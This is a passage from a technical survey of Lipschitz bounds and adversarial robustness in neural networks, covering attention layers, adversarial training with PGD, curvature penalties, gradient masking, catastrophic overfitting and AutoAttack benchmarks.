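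The effect of width is less obvious. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional and residual networks of increasing width and measured the root mean square of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the training images. This average can't exceed the largest sampled slope, so it is a more cautious lower estimate. It rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit every training label, then fell. The error on test images also peaked near that width, a pattern known as double descent. The product of norms and the slopes measured on test images and random noise followed the same curve. Khromov and Singh independently found the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100.

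Gamba and colleagues' measurements during training suggest an explanation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomly changed. Narrow networks never fitted all the labels, and their slopes soon levelled off. Networks close to the critical width took a long time to fit the last few labels and kept getting steeper throughout. Much wider networks fitted all the labels quickly, and their slopes then rose only slowly. The weights of these wider networks also ended up closer to their starting values, relative to the size of those values.

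These networks had no batch normalisation or weight decay, both of which affect how easy a network is to fool. The falling slope alone does not prove that wider networks have more distant boundaries, because the margins could fall too.

Wrong labels can make the slope rise or fall. Suppose the correct label is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. If a few labels are wrong, a network that fits them has to switch between 1 and −1 over short distances, which makes it steeper. If all the labels are random and the network is too small to memorise them, the best it can do is output zero everywhere, with a Lipschitz constant of zero. Khromov and Singh tested this on convolutional networks by shuffling between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. As expected, the slope rose while a network could still fit the shuffled labels and fell once there were too many to fit. The widest networks fitted random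 labels with gentler slopes than narrower ones did.

### A measure that uses higher derivatives

The Lipschitz constant depends only on first derivatives. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, proposes the curvature rate as a measure of how quickly a function's successive derivatives grow. It is the slope of the best-fit line when the logarithm of the nth derivative's size is plotted against n, usually for n from 1 to 4. Each differentiation of sin(10x) multiplies its size by ten, so its curvature rate is ln 10, or about 2.3.

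This measures how fine the wiggles in a function are, not how steep it is. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, it doesn't depend on the units of the scores, because rescaling them shifts all the points on the plot equally. But a ReLU network's scores have no useful second derivatives, so the measure works only with smooth activations or a smooth function of the scores, such as the loss.

The paper's theory also has an inconsistency. It gives the curvature rate of a function as −log R, where R is the distance within which the function's power series converges. For 1/(1 − x), R is 1, so this formula gives a rate of 0, but the paper also gives the rate as infinite. Infinity is correct under the paper's definition, because the nth derivative grows like n!. The formula would work only if the definition divided each derivative by n!.

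In experiments on two interleaved crescents of points, with 30% of the training labels wrong, the curvature rate kept rising after the test error had stopped improving. With correct labels, the rate had no clear relationship with test error. On MNIST, the rate fell from about −3.0 with correct labels to −4.5 with 40% of them wrong. Poschl attributes this drop to underfitting. A penalty on higher derivatives left accuracy on correctly labelled MNIST digits almost unchanged and made the network's predicted probabilities slightly more reliable.

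## Self-attention, which has no global limit on steepness

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, contain a layer called dot-product self-attention. Unlike the layers of a ReLU network, it has no finite Lipschitz constant. It is continuous everywhere, but no finite limit on its slope holds for all inputs.

### How attention mixes tokens

A transformer splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a vector. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and usually a square patch in an image. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens, which moves information between distant parts of the input.

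The layer computes the weights from the tokens themselves. It multiplies token i by one matrix to get a "query" and every token j by another to get a "key", and takes the dot product of each query with each key. A softmax turns the dot products for token i into positive weights that add up to 1:

output i = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · V xⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(xᵢ · A xⱼ).

The matrix A combines the query and key matrices with a fixed scaling factor, and V is a third matrix of trained weights. Most transformers run several of these "heads" side by side, each with its own matrices, and combine the results.

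Suppose each token is a single number, A and V are both 1, and the tokens are t, a and −a. The first output is then

(t·e^(t²) + a·e^(ta) − a·e^(−ta)) / (e^(t²) + e^(ta) + e^(−ta)).

At t = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the three tokens get equal weight and the output is their mean, which is zero. Raising t slightly moves weight from −a to a, and the output rises with a slope of (2a² + 1)/3, where 1/3 is the weight on t itself and 2a²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. The slope is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and grows without limit as a increases. In a ReLU network without offsets, by contrast, multiplying the whole input by ten leaves the slope unchanged.

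The output is steep only over a short range of t. With a = 10, raising t from 0 to 0.1 takes the output from 0 to 5.8, but the output is an average of the tokens, so it cannot go above 10. The slope falls to 0.75 by t = 0.5 and to 0.009 by t = 1. A larger a makes the steep range shorter and steeper but never produces a jump.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no global limit on steepness for tokens with any number of coordinates, any number of heads and every ℓp norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, as long as no weight matrix is zero. The proof sets one token to zero and spreads the others out. Adding offsets to the queries and keys does not create a limit. The steepness is unbounded because the dot product multiplies one part of the input by another. The softmax alone has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of only 1/2.

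Kim and colleagues also designed L2 attention, an alternative that computes the weights from the squared distance between query and key and uses the same matrix to produce both. A token then gives little weight to tokens far from it. In the three-token example, the slope at t = 0 is at most about 1.65 for any value of a. For the full layer with N tokens, they proved an upper limit on the ℓ2 constant that grows roughly as √N · log N but does not depend on how large the tokens are.

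### Tokens of limited size

Ordinary attention does have a finite constant if no token's vector is longer than some radius R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens a single head's constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

When R is large, this grows in proportion to R² and to √n. For the three-token example with R = 10 it gives 625.

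Growth with √n occurs when many tokens attend to the same one. If all n outputs copy token 5, moving that token by 1 moves every output by 1, and the full list of outputs by √n. Castin and colleagues proved that growth of this order is unavoidable in the worst case, unless n is exponentially large in R². For such long inputs they give another limit, which does not depend on n but contains the factor e^(2‖A‖R²), or e^200 in the example. They checked BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, and concluded that real inputs are never long enough for the second limit to be the useful one.

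On real text the slope grew more slowly. Castin and colleagues ran passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles through BERT and a GPT-2 with random weights, and computed the slopes of individual attention layers. The slopes grew roughly as n^(1/4), so a passage 16 times as long doubled the slope, where √n growth would have quadrupled it. Steep inputs that they built by hand did follow √n. Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception, with slopes that could grow faster than √n, apparently because the size of its token vectors was correlated with passage length.

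### What normalisation layers change

Transformers normally keep R fixed with normalisation layers. LayerNorm subtracts a token's mean from each of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, and LayerNorm also adds an offset. If the factors are 1 and the offsets are 0, a token with 768 coordinates ends up with length √768, about 27.7, whatever its length was before. The attention layer therefore never receives the arbitrarily large tokens that the proof of unlimited steepness depends on.

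LayerNorm and RMSNorm, like batch normalisation during training, can be steep when they divide by a number close to zero. RMSNorm multiplies a token of length 0.01 by about 2,770, and magnifies a small change perpendicular to it by the same factor. Brau and colleagues note that LayerNorm's gain grows without limit as the variance within a token approaches zero. Software usually limits the gain by adding a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. If the constant is 0.00001, the gain cannot exceed about 316 times the largest learned factor.

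With that constant and ordinary activation functions, a whole transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant, though the provable bound may be extremely large. A simpler argument also applies to images, because pixel values stay between 0 and 1 and, as Kim and colleagues point out, any continuously differentiable function has a finite Lipschitz constant on such a bounded region. Self-attention's lack of a global constant therefore mainly makes it harder to prove that a transformer is robust, and isn't evidence that transformers are especially fragile.

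### Where the attention goes

A limit based only on R ignores how the layer distributes its attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a limit on the slope at a particular input X, the matrix of all the tokens:

slope ≤ ‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · s).

P is the table of attention weights, and s is the largest slope of the softmax over all its rows. If the two largest weights in a row are p₁ and p₂, the slope there is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound is 1/2 when a token divides its attention equally between two others, but only 1/196 when the token spreads its attention evenly over 196 patches, and zero when one token gets all of it.

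In the three-token example with a = 10, this limit is about 134 at t = 0, where the slope of the first output is 67. At t = 1 nearly all the first token's attention goes to a, and the limit drops to about 1.5. The limit based on R = 10 is 625 in both cases. Yudin and colleagues found their limit tighter than earlier ones in every layer and head of ViT-L, a large vision transformer, on ImageNet photographs. In theory their limit can grow faster with the number of tokens than the limit of Castin and colleagues, but in practice the factor s more than offset this.

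They then trained a smaller vision transformer with a penalty that pushes attention towards the extremes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, the penalty clearly reduced the slope of the network (measured without its first layer). Accuracy after a four-step gradient search with an ℓ∞ size of 2/255 (two grey levels per pixel) rose from 27.5% to 32.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Against AutoAttack, a stronger suite of searches, accuracy at the same perturbation size rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%.

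### Transformers with an enforced limit

A penalty discourages steepness during training but does not guarantee any particular limit. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept a provable limit on steepness throughout training. They divided the dot products by the key dimension d instead of the usual √d. Combined with a further factor of 1/3, this gives attention a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 as long as the tokens have a root mean square of at most 1. Ordinary residual connections can double the limit at every layer, so in a network with N layers they added (N − 1)/N of the input to 1/N of the block's output. They also removed the normalisation layers and, after each training step, shrank weight matrices to keep their norms below a chosen cap.

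Their smaller model had 2 million weights and learned from Shakespeare's text. With a limit below 2 it reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token, and its loss was lower than that of a standard baseline (1.29 against 1.47), although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The larger models had 145 million weights and learned from internet text:

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Limit on Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
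|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Ordinary | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

LipsFormer, a 2023 design, replaces the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity but does not constrain the weights during training. The limits in the table apply to the largest root mean square of any token, so they are not directly comparable with ℓ2 constants.

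Matching the ordinary model took four times as much training text and a limit of 10^264. A limit that large guarantees nothing useful, because it covers only changes far smaller than the rounding error in the network's own arithmetic. The true constant may be much lower, since the small internal values suggest that the network operates far from the worst case. Newhouse and colleagues did not try to tighten the limit. The constraints did make training stable without normalisation, whereas the same architecture diverged without the constraints.

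The robustness tests covered only small CIFAR-10 networks without attention. Two of these networks had the same accuracy of about 45%, but one had a limit on steepness of 15.2 and the other 7,619. The network with the lower limit kept more of its accuracy as the adversarial changes grew. Whether the constrained transformers are harder to fool remains untested.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, changed the attention formula instead. Their layer multiplies the weighted average by a small step size η and subtracts the result from the token. Suppose the token t varies while the other tokens (the context) stay fixed at 0, 10 and −10. The slope of the average then equals the variance of the context tokens under the attention weights, which cannot exceed 100. With η = 2/100, the slope of t − η · average lies between −1 and 1, and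 at t = 0 it is −0.33. Furuya and colleagues proved that transformers built this way can approximate any function whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in the varying token and finite in the context. The proof assumes that the tokens come from a bounded region, because η depends on the largest token, and it does not cover how well such a network would train.

Brau and colleagues write that no transformer has yet obtained robustness guarantees at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they see Lipschitz limits in transformers as more useful for stable training.

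### Text comes in steps

For a language model, all these limits apply to embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. Text cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, because the vocabulary is fixed and each token has one vector. The smallest edit replaces one vector with another some distance away. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded, so assuming that inputs lie within a ball is a mild restriction in practice.

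A limit on the slope then helps only if it is small compared with the gaps between embeddings. Newhouse and colleagues kept the root mean square of each embedding at or below 1, so two embeddings can differ by up to 2. Even with a limit of 10, replacing one token could change the output by as much as 20. Two words with nearly the same meaning don't necessarily have nearby vectors.

Images do not have this problem. A vision transformer usually turns each patch of pixels into a vector with a linear layer, so a small change to the pixels produces a small change in the embeddings.

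### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its image encoder, often a version of CLIP, turns the picture into tokens, which a language model reads together with the question. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, with 4 to 7 billion weights each, on 100 ImageNet photographs. Adversarial changes with an ℓ∞ size of 0.002 to 0.005, about half a grey level to just over one, made the models' descriptions diverge from those of the original photographs. At the lower end of that range, the descriptions kept much of their meaning. Saving the altered images in an ordinary file format would round away or distort changes this small, so the result is better evidence of the models' sensitivity than of a practical threat.

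*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder fails almost completely at a perturbation size of 8/255. Versions with encoders trained on adversarial examples kept part of their performance.

Changes not designed to cause errors can also alter a model's answers. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed when an image moved by a few pixels. Answers that stayed the same under such changes were much more likely to be correct. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on a set of changes that preserved each image's meaning. For about 38% of images, at least one of these changes altered the model's answer. Laying text over the picture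 had the largest effect, altering the answer for 24%. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) shows that a slight shift in exposure can also change an answer.

These everyday changes look small to a person but are often large in ℓ2. Moving a photograph by three pixels changes the value of nearly every pixel near an edge, so a different answer does not imply that the function is steep. The adversarial results are better evidence of steepness, but they come from fairly small open models, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of these experiments shows that attention causes the errors, and AlexNet, which has no attention layers, was also easy to fool.

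## CIFAR-10 networks trained on worst-case perturbations

A search for adversarial examples can also supply training images. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013 but reported only the retrained network's accuracy on ordinary digits. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images found by a stronger search and then attacked the networks. Their best network labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step search that could change each pixel value by up to eight grey levels (ε = 8/255). The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on ordinary images, but networks trained that way get almost nothing right under a search this strong. Eight grey levels has since become the usual limit on perturbations for CIFAR-10.

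### A search inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image x, with correct label y, by the largest loss within the permitted distance:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all changes with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner maximization searches for adversarial examples, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on those it finds. If the maximum is close to zero for an image, no permitted change can make the network mislabel it.

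Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), used here to increase the loss. The search starts from a random point within ε of the image. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a pixel value is 100 and may range from 92 to 108. From a random start at 103, three upward steps of two grey levels take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. After seven steps, training uses the altered image, with its original label, to update the weights.

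Updating on the altered image makes sense if the search has found the true maximum, because the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights then equals the gradient of the loss at that image (Danskin's theorem). The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. The loss of a ReLU network is not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

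Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images to see whether it was missing much worse changes. The changes it found were far apart but had very similar losses. This is good evidence that other gradient searches will not do much better, although it does not rule out isolated peaks in the loss that such searches rarely reach.

Adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training does. Small networks that ordinary training made accurate sometimes gave every image the same label when trained adversarially. Adversarial training also takes much more computation, because each step of the search for a worst-case perturbation requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that with a ten-step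 search, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation.

### What the search penalises

If the loss is roughly linear near an image, then L(x + δ) is about L(x) + ∇ₓL(x) · δ. The largest value of the last term for changes of up to ε per pixel is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s. To first order, adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

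L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁.

The second term penalizes the steepness of the loss at each training image. If the limit is on the ℓ2 length of the change, the penalty is instead ε times the ℓ2 length of the gradient.

This first-order approximation can miss most of the increase in loss. Suppose a two-class network gives an image's correct class a probability of 99%, which corresponds to a margin of 4.6 and a loss of 0.01. Suppose also that the margin is exactly linear in the pixels, and that the worst permitted change lowers it by 9.2, to −4.6. The correct class then has a probability of 1% and the loss is 4.6. But at the original image the loss rises by only 0.01 for each unit the margin falls, so the approximation predicts a loss of about 0.10. Although the margin is linear, the loss curves because cross-entropy is nearly flat for confident correct answers and steep for wrong ones. A full search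 avoids this error because it measures the loss at the perturbed image.

### Flattening the function directly

If adversarial training works by making the function flatter, a penalty on steepness or curvature might do the same job with less computation. The oldest such penalties act on the Jacobian and add

λ · Σ (∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ)²

to the loss, where the sum runs over all classes k and inputs i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This sum is the square of the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) uses it because penalising the spectral norm directly requires an expensive matrix decomposition. With ten classes, the Frobenius norm is at most √10, or 3.2, times the spectral norm, so it is a reasonable substitute. For a linear classifier, *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) notes, the penalty is the same as weight decay. *Improving DNN Robustness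 to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied it specifically against adversarial examples.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that penalizing the gradient of the loss, computed only at unaltered ImageNet photographs, gave 52% robust accuracy. Adversarial training with a three-step search gave 56%, and the penalty needed 60% as much computation. Researchers had long considered gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training. The result depended on smooth activation functions. One likely reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network at an image contains no information about the slope beyond the nearest point where it changes abruptly.

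Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, penalised the curvature of the loss instead. They had found that a few extra rounds of training on adversarial examples made the loss around CIFAR-10 images much less curved. Reducing curvature can increase the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified input. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 at the image along some line and must rise by 1 before the label changes. If the loss is linear, the label changes at a distance of 1. If its second derivative is 4, the loss rises by r + 2r² over a distance r, so the label changes at a distance of 0.5.

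Their method, CURE, adds a multiple of

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

to the loss. Here z is the sign of the gradient scaled to length one, and h is a short step. The penalty is large when the gradient changes over that step. They chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most along the gradient. The cosine similarity between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE needs two backward passes per update and can start from a finished network.

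Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the loss's largest departure from a straight line anywhere within the permitted distance:

γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The loss after any permitted change δ is at most L(x) + |δ · ∇ₓL(x)| + γ. Local linearity regularisation adds weighted versions of the last two terms to the ordinary loss, using the δ that gives the maximum that defines γ. Finding that δ takes a shorter gradient search than adversarial training needs.

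The table gives both groups' results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Qin and colleagues try each wrong class in turn, which makes their search considerably stronger than a plain 20-step search.

| Network | Search used for testing | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
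| ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 20 steps | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 20 steps | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| WideResNet-40-8 | Every wrong class | CURE | 84.45% | 45.51% |
| WideResNet-40-8 | Every wrong class | Adversarial | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| WideResNet-40-8 | Every wrong class | Local linearity | 86.28% | 52.81% |

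Ordinary networks start from zero accuracy under attack, so CURE reproduced between 83% and 91% of the benefit of adversarial training in these comparisons, and local linearity regularisation exceeded it. On ImageNet, with changes of up to four grey levels, local linearity regularisation reached 47.0% accuracy on 1,000 test images after 7 hours of training, while adversarial training reached 39.7% after 36 hours on the same hardware. These figures are now well below the best, but they are still the most direct evidence that flattening the loss accounts for most of what adversarial training achieves. CURE is the cleaner test because it never trains on the loss of an altered image, whereas local linearity regularisation searches the whole permitted neighbourhood and so more closely resembles adversarial training.

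Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call these results somewhat surprising because Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. The two findings need not conflict, since Goodfellow and colleagues were describing the scores, while these penalties act on the loss. In the two-class example, the scores are perfectly linear but the loss is strongly curved. For an image that the network classifies correctly and confidently, the loss can stay close to linear throughout the neighbourhood only if the margin hardly changes there. Making the loss more linear therefore also makes it less steep. Qin and colleagues prove a version of this for cross-entropy, where a small γ forces |δ · ∇ₓL(x)| to be small too, apart from an approximation error.

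A smooth-looking loss is a poor measure of a network's robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD searches on small networks trained to recognise clothing. Networks adversarially trained with different values of ε had clearly different robust accuracies, but in all of them the loss rose along similar paths and the gradient's direction was about equally consistent from step to step.

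### Defences that hide their errors

A gradient search can also fail to find a misclassified input because the network's gradients are useless for the search, a problem called gradient masking. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that gradient masking was widespread. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, seven relied on it. The three researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

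One attack technique works on defences that include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel value. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass, but in the backward pass treats the rounding as if it returned its input unchanged. This is roughly true, so the resulting gradient points towards the errors. For defences that make random changes to the image, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

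Masking may be present if a search without gradients finds more errors than one that uses them, or if extra steps keep finding many more errors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their larger CURE network for both. Its accuracy was 41.1% after 100 steps, almost the same as after 20, and 44.5% under a gradient-free search. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automatically runs such checks before measuring robust accuracy.

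*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces a network's last layer with one that compares the image's features with a typical example of each class. The new layer builds these examples partly from the labels that the original network gives to the current batch of images. A tiny change to an image can switch one of those labels and make the new layer's output jump, so this defence is discontinuous in the strict sense. Wang warns that a naive test would overstate its robustness, and so also attacks it with images perturbed to fool several substitute networks, including the original one.

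### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a single search step would remove most of the extra cost. Qin and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-28-10 with different numbers of steps and tested each version with their strongest search:

| Search steps during training | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 45.9% | 87.7% |
| 8 | 46.0% | 87.2% |
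| 16 | 46.1% | 86.8% |

The departure from linearity γ was around 10 after training with one or two steps and around 0.1 after training with four or more. Plots of the loss around a test image were jagged after one-step training and smooth after eight-step training.

A one-step search jumps straight to the edge of the permitted region, so training never checks the images in between. Suppose the loss is 0.2 at a photograph, rises to 5 at a distance of four grey levels, and falls back to 0.2 at eight. One-step training measures only the low loss at eight, so it does not correct the bad error at four. The network has learned to be steep where training does not measure the loss. *SORA* (2026) points out that the loss can rise and then fall like this only if it curves sharply along the gradient.

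Partway through training, a network can lose its resistance to multi-step searches for worst-case perturbations while still resisting a one-step search. This change, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, is often sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a ten-step search fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the network continued to resist the one-step search. Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches and found one interval in which accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under the ten-step search fell from 44% to 11%. Over that interval, the cosine similarity between the image changes produced by the one-step and ten-step searches fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The result was gradient masking, with measured accuracy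 as high as 86% under a three-step search with small steps.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving the weights in a straight line from this average to their collapsed values changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back toward the average. This is a better explanation of why training fails to recover than of why the collapse starts. Pan measured the agreement between searches rather than the curvature of the loss.

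Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on a small set of held-out images drops by more than eight points. Combined with penalties that keep the scores of original and altered images close together, it reached 50.45% robust accuracy over four runs, compared with 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights, which took about twice as long. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Because there were so few runs, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse with the reset could still be as high as 53%. The reset also does not work for plain one-step training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

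### What AutoAttack adds

Robust accuracy depends so much on the search for perturbations that comparing defences requires a common test. The usual one is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) quotes their description of it as "parameter-free" and "user-independent". Users don't have to choose a step size, so they can't weaken the test by choosing a bad one.

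AutoAttack runs four searches, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one raising the ordinary loss and the other targeting particular wrong classes. The third looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. The fourth changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

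Targeting particular classes can considerably lower the measured accuracy. In the study by Qin and colleagues, the adversarially trained WideResNet-40-8 had an accuracy of 55.26% when the search targeted whichever wrong class was currently closest, and 49.79% when it tried every wrong class. AutoAttack is also a search, so its result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a lower limit requires a proof.

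### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench ranking with ordinarily trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The table shows the most robust model for each of the four tests and how much accuracy robust models lose on average relative to ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

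| Dataset and permitted change | Most robust model, ordinary accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss, similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

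Comparing adversarially trained networks with the best ordinary models overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary models often have better architectures. Comparing networks with the same architecture is fairer but rough. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the exact one. The training data also differs. The best robust CIFAR-10 model seems to lose only about two points of accuracy compared with an ordinary WideResNet, but robust networks of its kind learn from hundreds of millions of generated images in addition to CIFAR-10's own 50,000. An ordinary network trained on the same data might be more accurate than that WideResNet.

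The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. Much of the work since then tests training methods on small networks, where robust accuracy is far lower. For example, *Robust Alignment* (2026) tries to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy, and the earlier methods in its comparison reach about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Would larger networks solve it?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much adversarial training could improve with more computation. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted formulas relating the loss to network size, number of images and image quality. According to the formulas, the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it had learned from. With a better balance of network size and data, and more computation, they trained a WideResNet-94-16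 to 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. The 75.28% model has the same architecture but was modified after training with a technique called MeanSparse.

According to the formulas, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. The exact figure is unreliable because it is roughly a billion times the computation used in the largest runs behind the formulas, but it still suggests that simply enlarging the networks of 2024 is an impractical way to close the gap.

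They then tested whether people would do better than their best network, which AutoAttack had fooled on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled those altered images and got about 64% right on average, 25% below their score on the unaltered versions. If people labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

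Some of the altered images no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of four labellers (three people and GPT-4) got it right. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, an altered horse might now look like a deer. The standard test still counts the network's answer on such an image as an error, although the image is not an adversarial example in Petersen and Zech's sense, because a person would no longer put it in the original class.

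The three labellers were a small sample and not very independent, since they came from the team that built the network. The comparison also favours people, because the search looked for changes that would fool the network, not people. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which still left a large difference.

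## Image classifiers built with a Lipschitz constant of one

Adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust. The inequality between margin and boundary distance can provide a proof, but it is usually not a useful one for ordinary networks because the provable upper bounds on their Lipschitz constant L are too loose. Some researchers therefore build networks only from layers that cannot increase the size of a change to their input, which keeps L at or below 1 throughout training.

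Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with an L = 1 network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. The L = 1 network had a margin of only about 0.34, yet no perturbation smaller than 0.24 could change the label it assigned.

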